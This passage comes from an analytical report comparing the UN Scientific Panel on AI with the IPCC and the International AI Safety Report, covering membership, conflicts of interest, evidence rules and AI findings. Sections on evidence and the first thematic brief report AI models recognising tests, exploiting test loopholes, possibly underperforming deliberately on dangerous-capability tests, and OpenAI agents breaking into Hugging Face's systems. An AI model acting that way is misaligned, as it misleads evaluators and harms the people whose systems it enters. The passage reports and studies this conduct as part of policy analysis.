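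The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's record of the meeting. She cited sovereignty and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) also quotes her saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The UN's record contains no explanation from Paraguay.

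The panel cannot regulate anything, so part of this objection does not apply. The concern about competition is relevant, because a government that sees AI as a contest may not want a trusted international body describing the dangers of its leading companies' products. In her recorded objections, Lovelace opposed the panel itself and did not single out any of its members. Two Americans, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, took their seats despite the objections.

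Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, who is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank. Ukraine's delegate said this raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". The Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject him alone, and it abstained. Voting on the whole list protects scientists from governments that want to block them individually, but it also means that nobody has to publicly answer a reasonable question about one member.

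### Who the 40 members are

The UN's *Panel Members* gives each member's nationality and main posts. Sorted by the UN's five regional groups, the seats fall as follows:

| Regional group | Panel members | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 | 29 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 |
| Africa | 8 | 54 |
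| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 |

The Western group has about one panel member for every two countries, and Africa one for every seven. This is uneven, but much less so than AI research. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The panel has 19 women and 21 men.

The balance is weaker than the table suggests, because the rule considers members' nationality and not where they work. Six members with other nationalities hold posts at American universities. Of the eight Africans, four work mainly at universities in Europe or North America, and a fifth leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. This doesn't make them poor choices. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg who also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. But some members may have left their countries too long ago to offer the local knowledge those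 countries hoped for, such as how ministries buy software or why schools don't use any.

Regional balance seems to have affected what the panel discussed. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the debate among members had ranged from risks to opportunities, and that members from the developing world had argued strongly for looking at opportunities (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). She also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that members from rival countries had agreed on most issues remarkably easily. She had reason to be upbeat, since she was describing her own panel to the governments that appointed it. Still, a panel of 40 Western computer scientists would probably have spent less time on farming and on languages that AI handles poorly.

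The panel's members vary less by discipline than by country. Judging by their biographies, about three quarters are computer scientists or AI engineers. The rest include a philosopher, two physicists, a physician, a journalist and Sonia Livingstone, a British expert on children's rights online. Only one biography mentions a career in economics, that of Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund who now leads AI product development. Yet one of the panel's seven working groups covers labour, productivity and development. Velasco and colleagues wanted social scientists to assess AI's effects on society, but the panel has few.

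The order in which subjects and experts are chosen explains some of this. The IPCC agrees on an outline and then recruits people for each chapter, so economists write about economics. The UN chose its experts first, and they then chose their subjects. Bengio told the Assembly that members ranked the working groups and joined the ones where they felt most useful. The panel can consult outsiders informally, and he said it might set up a regular way of doing so. It should, because 40 people, however well chosen, cannot cover everything from cybersecurity to child development.

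The members elected Bengio (Canada) and Ressa (the Philippines) as co-chairs at their first meeting. The resolution required one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. In an earlier draft the Secretary-General would have appointed the chairs, so the final text gave the members more independence. Ressa has spent years reporting on online disinformation and being a target of it, so she knows a different side of the subject from Bengio, but both had warned publicly about AI or online platforms before they took the job. Ressa reminded the Assembly that she had spoken there of an "information Armageddon".

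Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, think the panel's composition might tilt the report. They complain that the report gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, covers the harms of existing systems only thinly, and so reflects the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics. The list of working groups is a partial answer, because the whole panel chose the seven themes, which include human rights, children, culture and the economy. But the list doesn't explain why some themes got more prominence than others in the final text.

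The two AI assessments share other people besides Bengio. Balaraman Ravindran, a member of the UN Panel, was India's nominee to advise the safety report in July 2025. The UN's nominee was Amandeep Gill, who heads its digital technology office and coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. Some overlap is hard to avoid when both bodies want the same well-known experts, and it helps them avoid duplicating work. But it further entangles two assessments already linked by Bengio's double role.

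### Should AI companies' employees be authors?

The Council on Foreign Relations counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. From the biographies, they appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads the Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, a business software company. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

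The count of four understates the panel's commercial ties. At least six other members run companies, helped to found them or hold senior posts in them. They include Awa Bousso Dramé, the chief executive of CoastGIS, and Neznamov at Sberbank. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business before he became director of a Chinese research laboratory. The limit on affiliations does little to reduce these ties, because it stops Google from having three employees on the panel but would allow twenty companies to have two each.

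Morse and colleagues, at Oxford, write that industry professionals have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". Someone who has trained a frontier model will also have seen tests fail in ways that were never published. But an employee who serves on the panel in a personal capacity is still bound by an employment contract, and probably cannot share the most useful facts.

One argument against having industry researchers write the assessment is that industry already funds much of AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this funding favours commercial uses over the study of AI's effects on society, and that some of the companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Governments disagreed about their own influence on the panel but widely agreed that it needed protection from big technology companies, and four employees of such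 companies then joined it.

The ozone treaty's technology panel deliberately recruited engineers from industry. It had to tell governments which uses of ozone-destroying chemicals companies could give up, how soon and at what cost, and few academics or officials knew. The panel set up a committee for each kind of use, such as refrigeration, foams, solvents and fire-fighting, and filled them largely with people who handled the chemicals at work. Electronics engineers, for example, knew whether a factory could clean circuit boards without CFC-113, a common solvent, and some were testing the alternatives themselves. The committees' findings gave governments the confidence to tighten the treaty's deadlines several times during the 1990s.

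This worked for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI. Many of the engineers came from companies that bought the chemicals, and a buyer has little reason to keep a solvent once something else cleans as well. The questions were also narrow and practical, so engineers from rival firms could catch each other's exaggerations. The method worked less well when members wanted to keep a chemical. The committee on methyl bromide, a pesticide, included many people with a stake in its continued use and struggled to agree.

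An AI developer's employee who assesses frontier models is closer to the methyl bromide case. The electronics engineers' equivalent would be staff of a hospital or bank that uses AI models and could switch suppliers. This suggests asking developers' staff about practical matters, such as what a safeguard costs or how long a test takes, and having others judge whether the products are dangerous. By this standard, Tadesse's work applying AI with governments and non-profits raises few difficulties. Nickel's raises more, because he leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of frontier AI. Nobody has found an easy answer, because the panel most needs the knowledge that such work provides.

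In April 2025, Morse and colleagues proposed separating the two roles. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write the main report. This would exclude current employees and anyone with significant consulting income, but not former employees. Four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists would supply the material, and each could include at most three people with ties to industry or civil society. An advisory council of companies, including both large developers and small firms, would meet the committee at least three times a year.

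The UN did not adopt the cap proposed by Morse and colleagues, which would have limited industry experts to 15% to 20% of a working group. On a crude count the panel would meet it anyway, since four of its 40 members, or 10%, are company employees. But under the proposal, industry experts would have had no seat on the committee that wrote the report, whereas every member of the UN Panel is an author of the whole report. The UN Panel's groups are also smaller. If each of the 40 members joined only one of the seven groups, a group would have about six people, and a single company employee would have considerable influence. The resolution does not prevent several company employees from choosing the same group.

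Using AI companies as reviewers, as the safety report does, may get their knowledge with the least loss of control over the text. A company can point out a mistake in a draft, but the chair and the writers decide whether it is one.

### What members have to disclose

The UN's disclosure rule got weaker and then stronger as governments negotiated. The first draft of the resolution, in March 2025, said that all candidates "shall" disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed the clause (ICC, 2025). By June, a draft had changed "shall" to "encourages" (UN, 2025). The final resolution "requires" disclosure, both at nomination and on an ongoing basis after appointment.

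It does not require anyone to publish the results. Tucker and colleagues found in July that the panel had released no declarations of individual members' interests. They compared this with three other bodies:

- The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

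Keeping the forms private is not unusual, but the UN Panel, unlike the IPCC, has no known body that reads them and can act on what they contain. The IPCC's member governments decide its conflict-of-interest policy, while the UN resolution left the UN Panel to write its own procedures. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write them, so members will regulate themselves.

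At the June briefing, the EU asked how the panel handles conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa distinguished interest, which she called healthy, from interference. She listed the safeguards against interference: continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who may attend meetings or see documents. Members also raise any concerns about undue influence with each other. These measures should keep a company from listening in, but they don't address members who sincerely share their employer's view of the world. Ressa mentioned no rule that would keep members out of discussions of their own employer's products.

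Tucker and colleagues want such a rule, a standing committee to apply it and some attention to balance within each writing team. Of everything they ask for, this would probably do the most good. Publishing 40 declarations would tell readers that Nickel works for Meta, which is already on the UN's website, though it might also reveal shares and consulting fees that are not listed there.

The panel's named funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel gave no amounts or conditions and did not separate money from help in kind, but they add that this is not evidence of capture. (Their own publisher, Tech Policy Press, discloses that it has received Omidyar money too.) In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s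 Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties are less direct than a job at one of the companies, and they may not have influenced anything. But the panel would have been in a much better position if it had published the details itself in July.

### How much say should governments have?

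Developing countries and richer ones disagreed from the start of the negotiations about who should write the assessment. The developing countries' bloc, the Group of 77 and China (G77), wanted a panel similar to the IPCC. Governments would nominate and elect the experts on the panel's bureau, and scientific criteria would decide the rest. An early paper from Costa Rica and Spain, the two countries running the talks, included a selection committee, but the G77 "strongly" rejected the committee as unnecessary. The bloc also wanted a light link to governments for guidance on administration and governance.

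The negotiators looked for a compromise over successive drafts. In March 2025 they proposed 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General, alongside an advisory committee of 40 elected by the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. By May they had changed this to a single panel of 40, appointed by a separate committee. Ten of the committee's members would be elected from governments' nominees and ten chosen by the Secretary-General, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. In June Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil-society group, warned against a "purely state-led selection process" and asked for a broader role for other interested groups. The final text has no committee, and the General Assembly appoints panel members proposed by the Secretary-General.

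Developing countries wanted a say in who writes the report and what the writers examine, mainly because they expect to live with AI systems that other countries build. Ressa described their position to the Assembly as depending on systems "you did not build, cannot inspect, and do not control". A country in that position can't easily correct the report afterwards. The G77 also saw the matter as one of sovereignty and equity. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, the bloc's speaker said its "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had given up its priorities, according to the UN's account of the meeting.

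Richer states argued that the panel had to be independent to be credible. If governments can steer the authors, readers will suspect that they have steered the findings, and a scientist who hopes for renomination may avoid saying anything unwelcome. The EU said that it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. France told the June briefing that complete independence from both political power and money was an absolute prerequisite. They could point to the IPCC, whose government approval sessions have become harder as climate politics has become more bitter. Independence was also easier for richer states to support because they already have AI institutes, leading universities and, in a few cases, the companies that develop generative AI.

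Morse and colleagues were closer to the developing countries on this. They suggested that a council of 40 member states, elected by the Assembly, approve the list of experts. The International Civil Aviation Organization's council of 36 member states already appoints that body's technical experts this way. They argued that governments would be more likely to use the report if they had helped choose its authors.

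The developing countries have the better precedent on the narrow question of who picks the people. Governments have elected the IPCC's bureau for decades, and the IPCC's science has remained credible. Letting governments edit the text threatens independence more than letting them choose the authors, and they can do one without the other. The G77 still gained something. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), it praised the "broad geographical representation" of the Secretary-General's list, and the co-chairs must hear governments' views up to twice a year.

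The richer states also failed to close off every route of influence over the panel. Governments wanted UN staff to give only logistical help and were unwilling to hand the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office. That office nevertheless helped to review the candidates and now coordinates the secretariat, although the panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Three of the four named funders are rich governments. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions so that no donor's money is tied to a particular piece of work. Until that happens, a poor country that could not get a formal channel to the panel may reasonably suspect that some rich countries have an informal one.

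## What evidence goes in, and how fast

An assessment can include only evidence that meets its rules and exists by its deadline. The IPCC has the most detailed rules. AI assessors have accepted looser ones and report much more often.

### What the IPCC admits

The IPCC's procedures (2018) prioritize peer-reviewed work, which independent specialists have checked before publication. Authors may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, companies and research institutes, but must take extra care over quality. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs, social media, broadcasts and scientists' private messages are not acceptable.

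An IPCC author who wants to cite a document that the public cannot get has to send a copy to the IPCC's staff, and any reviewer may ask to see it. The secretariat keeps the copy after publication in case somebody reports an error. A similar rule would help with AI, where companies hold so much of the evidence. But experts can sign up to review an IPCC draft, and few AI companies would show confidential test results to such an open group. An AI version would probably need a small group of reviewers who had agreed to keep the documents secret.

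Each IPCC working group also sets cut-off dates. For the last full assessment, a journal had to accept a paper roughly one to three months before the authors finished their final draft, according to the IPCC (2021). The physical science group's deadline was 31 January 2021. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on that report's citations counted 290 papers from that January, because scientists had hurried to get their work accepted in time.

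The deadline still applies after publication. Under the IPCC's procedure for errors, officials can correct only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. They cannot add later findings, however important. This keeps the text stable, so governments that quote it are quoting the same version. AI test results can be out of date within months, so an AI assessment under the same rule would often be wrong.

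### Knowledge that nobody has published

These rules leave out knowledgeable people who don't publish. A herder may know how a pasture has changed over forty years, even if no journal has recorded it. IPBES, the biodiversity platform, needs this kind of knowledge, and in 2017 its member governments adopted a procedure for using it.

Authors first meet members of Indigenous peoples and local communities to agree on the questions. They then gather material, which can include oral accounts as well as published studies. Later they invite the communities to workshops to comment on drafts, and they share the results with the communities at the end. The procedure requires free, prior and informed consent, so a community can refuse to let the authors use what it knows. These steps take time, and a reviewer in another country cannot look up an elder's account to check it. The workshops partly make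 up for this lack of outside checking, because the people who supplied the knowledge can say whether the authors have understood it.

The IPCC has not gone as far. In background material for a workshop on the subject, the IPCC (2026) left open how much of this knowledge its authors should bring together and how much they should leave to the people who hold it.

AI assessors could use something similar. The Preliminary Report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A Tigrinya-speaking nurse would have spotted the mistake at once, but the report includes it because researchers had written it up. Nurses, teachers and people who label training data see many failures that nobody writes up. The panel plans "structured consultations", which could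 collect these failures if the panel invites more than scientists.

### Preprints and company documents

The International AI Safety Report could not have relied only on peer-reviewed work, because research comes out faster than journals can review it. Bengio's team acknowledged this in the January 2025 edition and instead listed signs of a good source: it makes an original contribution, describes earlier work accurately, explains its methods and their limits, responds to objections in good faith, and has been influential among scientists. Most of these criteria are sensible, but the last is hard to apply to new work, because a paper that came out a month ago has had no time to become influential unless it comes from a famous laboratory.

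Only five of the first 50 references in the UN Panel's Preliminary Report are journal articles. About a dozen are preprints, which researchers post online before any journal or conference has reviewed them. Seven are documents or web pages from AI companies. Several others are conference papers, which are peer reviewed and which computer scientists often prefer to journals. Further down the list are two blog posts that IPCC authors could not have used, one on Google's blog by its chief executive and one from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

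Company documents are good evidence for some questions. Anthropic's own policy is the best source on what the company has promised to do before it releases a dangerous model, but it is a poor source on whether the policy works. Assessors who exclude company documents lose information about such promises, while those who include them without comment may mislead readers about whether the policies work. It would help if both AI bodies marked which findings depend mainly on a company's own claims.

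### Why AI evidence is hard to assess

Even a careful paper about AI may rely on a test that does not measure what it seems to. One reason is that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own products. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI, governments mostly see the results that developers choose to share, so assurance depends on "developer goodwill". Leading companies have begun to hold back models that exceed certain levels of risk, but each company sets those levels itself and nobody outside verifies them. Drug companies also run their own trials, but under rules that regulators enforce.

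A model can also memorise a test's questions and answers if they appear in the huge collections of text it was trained on. It then scores well without being able to solve similar problems. Researchers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent this, but then outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good.

Tests also saturate, which means that models score too well for the test to separate a good model from a better one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026. Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but those soon start to saturate too. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, which they designed to be hard for these models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. AI assessors therefore have to piece a trend together from tests that each lasted a few years.

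Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can also distort the results. Bengio and colleagues report that models exploit loopholes in the tests, and the UN Panel adds that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not a person told it to. There is no reason to expect the drop in scores from deliberate failure to cancel out the rise from leaked answers. Deliberate failure is worse for safety, because a low score on a dangerous task is what a developer hopes to see.

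AI agents make all of this harder. An agent's behaviour depends on the tools and permissions it has, so the UN Panel thinks evaluators should test the whole system in the setting where people will use it. Several agents working together can also fail in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal.

Finally, most studies come from rich, English-speaking places. Economists have mainly studied advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, so they can say little about a street trader in Lagos who uses a chatbot to write advertisements. Safety research has a similar gap. Models produce unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data than in English, so a safety test in English can make a model look safer than it is for many of its users.

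Older assessments also make little use of literature in languages other than English. In the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), authors who worked on the last physical science report said in only 20% of responses that their chapter had assessed any. This gap does more damage in an assessment of AI, because a language model's behavior in Ethiopia depends heavily on the language used, while a satellite can measure rainfall there whatever language the farmers speak.

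### How to get better evidence

Giving independent evaluators deeper access to the models would probably help most. Outsiders can usually only type in questions and read the answers, which is a weak method if the model can recognise a test. The UN Scientific Panel on AI describes a promising alternative, in which researchers train a second program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. With closed models, only the developer can give them access to that activity. Access alone would not make evaluators independent, because if the company chooses who gets it, those who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

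Incident databases collect failures that happen in real use, where a model's ability to recognise tests matters much less. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain one, and the EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Such databases are better at showing that a kind of failure exists than at showing how common it is, because reports increase when journalists take an interest and nobody knows how many uses went well. They also miss much of what happens with open-weight models, since developers cannot see how people use a model after downloading it.

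A third source would be national reports, which the UN could collate. The UN's committee on atomic radiation already works partly this way, with its scientists combining the data on radiation exposure that governments send. Most governments would have little to report about frontier models. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the UN Panel. But governments could report on how people use AI and what goes wrong. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that works through mobile money and a local language. Police there would hear of it long before a developer in California.

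National reports are useful only if countries count the same things in the same way. The IPCC has a task force that writes methods for national greenhouse gas inventories, so that countries' figures are comparable. Nobody has agreed on what counts as one AI incident, or how serious one must be before a country reports it. The UN Panel could draft a short reporting form without waiting for a treaty, and poor countries would gain more from it than from another summary of American studies. The form would not overcome company secrecy, so governments would still need the disclosure duties that Casper and colleagues propose.

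### How often to report

The four bodies work at very different speeds.

| Body | Full assessment | In between |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Every six to seven years | Special reports on single subjects, such as cities |
| IPBES | About three years for each | Assessments of other subjects |
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly (January 2025, February 2026) | Key Updates (October and November 2025) |
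| UN Panel | Yearly (July 2026, next due for May 2027) | Thematic briefs (first in September 2026) |

The Safety Report added two short Key Updates between its first two full editions because its writers considered even a yearly report too slow. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. Limiting each update to one part of the subject let the writers take account of new models without reopening the whole report.

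The IPCC's evidence gets old mainly because the next edition takes so long. Its latest physical science report came out in August 2021, about six months after the cut-off date for evidence. The 2026 Safety Report appeared roughly two months after its own cut-off, only four months faster. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) gives April 2028 as the earliest date under consideration for the next physical science report. Until then, governments have a report whose newest evidence dates from January 2021.

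They may have to wait longer, because they cannot agree on a timetable. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they failed for the sixth time in a row in October 2026. One group wants all three main reports by late 2028, when countries finish a formal review of their progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come out after the review. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said that work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

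There are decent arguments for a slower timetable. Countries with few staff would struggle to review several long drafts in quick succession, and researchers need time to fill gaps in the literature (Carbon Brief, *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*). China, among others, warned that a compressed timetable could reduce participation by developing countries (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*). But a government that expects unwelcome findings also benefits if they arrive after the review is over, and it can make the same arguments.

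The UN Panel avoids this fight because the General Assembly decided on yearly reports when it created the panel, but those reports still burden small countries. An official who covers AI alongside telecoms and postal services now has two yearly reports to read, plus the updates and briefs. Language adds to the burden. Before the Geneva meeting in July, the panel posted its executive summary in the UN's six official languages, but its web page offered the full report only in English and French.

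### What speed costs in review

The IPCC planned to send the first full draft of its special report on cities to outside experts in October 2025 and to publish the report in March 2027, according to a newsletter from its working group on impacts. That schedule leaves 17 months for review and revision, whereas the UN Panel did all of its work in less than four months.

Some of the haste shows in the references. To support a statement that AI tools have brought gains in schools where teachers were well prepared, the UN Scientific Panel on AI cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, which gave children laptops. The study is not evidence about AI tools, though it may be a useful warning about technology in classrooms. An education researcher who checked that paragraph would have noticed. The reference list also includes several works twice, among them the 2026 Safety Report. These mistakes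 do not undermine the main findings, but a government that dislikes the report will look for them.

As a remedy, the panel promises to update the Preliminary Report during the year, and it describes any snapshot of the field as requiring "a commitment to revision". This is a reasonable trade-off when the alternative is a well-checked report about models that nobody uses any more. But it works only if readers come back for the corrections, and a delegate who has already based a negotiating position on the first version may not.

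### The first thematic brief

The panel's fastest work so far is its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel published it on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

No journal could have published a proper study of the incident by then. The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR (a non-profit that tests AI models), and wider research on how agents behave. These were fairly good sources for two months' work. OpenAI had reasons to play down its mistakes, but Hugging Face, as the injured party, had much less reason to protect OpenAI, so each account was some check on the other.

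The brief's evidence is stronger on what the agents did than on why they did it. To explain their behaviour, the panel drew partly on text the agents had produced as they worked, and compared some of it to "motivated reasoning" in people. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that such text is only plausible output, given the training data and the context, and not a record of intentions. This objection probably goes too far, since a written plan that matches later actions is useful evidence whatever produced it. But the Preliminary Report itself warned that a model's stated reasoning has to be faithful before anyone can rely on it.

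The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", a UN label for a text that the organisation's editors have not yet edited. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports that the panel did this to reach the leaders gathering in New York for the General Assembly's High-level Week. The label does not show how far outside specialists had checked the science. The panel will post later versions at the same web address and list the earlier ones, so anyone can see what has changed. The IPCC, by contrast, would have to leave new findings for its next report.

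The panel was right to give no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and to say that no reliable estimate exists. One incident shows that something can happen, but to work out how likely it is, the panel would also need to know how many comparable agents ran without trouble, and would have to assume that future agents will resemble today's. Tucker and colleagues object that mentioning human extinction at all, even with the panel's caveat, lends weight to a contested story. But the panel's job includes reporting expert disagreement, and it did say that some experts dismiss such outcomes as highly unlikely.

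The press release was less carefully worded. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel left open whether today's safeguards will work on future agents, then made the much stronger claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Xinhua put that claim in the headline and did not mention that the panel had declined to predict a severe loss of control. With a longer schedule, somebody might have noticed the mismatch. When a brief comes out during a summit, many of its intended readers will read only the news story.

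The panel also made no recommendations. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments to consider. But the choice of options, and the space given to each, can influence readers. Tucker and colleagues complain that the brief concentrates on technical fixes and says too little about making companies pay for the damage they cause. The panel did call civil liability "one established way" to put the costs on those responsible, before listing the difficulties of applying it to AI. It also faulted the company. The press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices".

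Tucker and colleagues have a better point when they ask why the panel chose this case. In July it had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects for briefs, and the first brief covered none of them. The panel had always meant to respond to events, and this one was serious. But a panel that waits for events will keep returning to sudden, dramatic failures. Data centres' growing demand for water and electricity is unlikely to cause a single incident that calls for a brief, so the panel will have to schedule that subject in advance.

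## What is known, disputed and unknown about generative AI

The two AI assessments agree on most of what generative AI can already do and on who builds it. But they are not fully independent, because Bengio leads both and the UN Panel cites the safety report repeatedly. Stanford University published a more independent assessment on 10 November 2026, the third report of its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). For this study, a panel of experts assesses the state of AI every five years. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired this year's panel of 12 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

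### Findings with good evidence

The rise in AI capabilities is the best-documented finding. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI. Several systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, much earlier than many experts had predicted. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws in real software, the success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

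Test scores can mislead because a model may have seen the answers in training, but some of the evidence comes from ordinary work. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025. In April 2026, it fixed 423 with help from Anthropic's Mythos model. A model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Nobody had known about the flaw, so the model could not have memorised it.

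METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can finish. Its researchers time human experts on software and research tasks, then work out the task length at which an agent succeeds about half the time. That length used to double every 6.6 months, but since October 2024 it has doubled every 4.6 months. In a year, it would grow about 3.5-fold at the old rate and 6-fold at the new one.

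Bengio and colleagues gave a more modest figure in February 2026. Agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Reliable completion is a stricter standard than success half the time, and closer to what an employer would want. They also found the models' abilities very uneven. Systems that answered expert-level science questions had trouble counting the objects in a picture, or recovering from their own small mistakes in a long task.

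AI also has real benefits, but much of the best evidence for them comes from narrower systems than chatbots. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. In India, doctors have used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands from blindness, partly because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified. The strongest evidence of benefits from generative AI itself comes from well-defined tasks in writing, programming and consulting.

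The UN Scientific Panel on AI describes at least one benefit more strongly in its executive summary than later in its report. In the summary, it credits agents in automated chemistry laboratories with making materials discovery ten times faster. Later, it credits the laboratories only with collecting data ten times as fast. Collecting data faster does not necessarily lead to useful materials faster, so the second claim is the better one to quote.

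More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. The exact number is uncertain because no company publishes a total across products and many people use several. But OpenAI reports nearly a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and several competitors report hundreds of millions, so the order of magnitude is right unless the companies have badly miscounted their users. Use varies widely by country. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

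Computing power is even more concentrated. In 2025 the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and those elsewhere 13. Further up the supply chain, ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes the chips and NVIDIA designs them, and each has at least 80% of its market.

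These figures exclude clusters that their owners have kept secret. They also count computers by location, so a Brazilian company that rents computers in Virginia adds to the American share. Correcting for these problems seems very unlikely to change the overall picture. According to Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the AI100 panel also found that a small number of American and Chinese actors dominate frontier development.

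Nobody seriously disputes that people use generative AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, including images of children. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse. How common the practice is remains much less certain. The UN Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people). But Bengio and colleagues warn that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe such harms are.

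The UN Panel is also careless with a statistic about deepfakes. It writes in one place that women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography, and in another that 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women. The second claim is much broader, because it also covers deepfakes of politicians and those used for financial fraud, so a delegate would be safer citing the first.

The last well-supported finding is that generative AI works poorly in most languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers train and tune their models for a small fraction of them. Even models built on dozens of languages work well in only a few, and recent studies suggest that the gap is not closing. The Tigrinya translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides" also rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis". The panel cites one estimate that more than 1,000 languages already have the social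 and digital foundations developers would need to include them, so the main obstacle for those languages is probably that nobody has paid for the work.

### The dispute over jobs

The best-known evidence that people are losing jobs to AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper uses records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States, which cover millions of workers month by month (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, talk, January 2026). It compares occupations that are more and less exposed to generative AI, following employment in each age group from before the release of ChatGPT.

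Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, such as software development, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations did not fall in the same way. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because a general slump in software should have hurt experienced workers too. The study also allowed for shocks to individual firms, so that a company cutting staff across the board would not drive the result.

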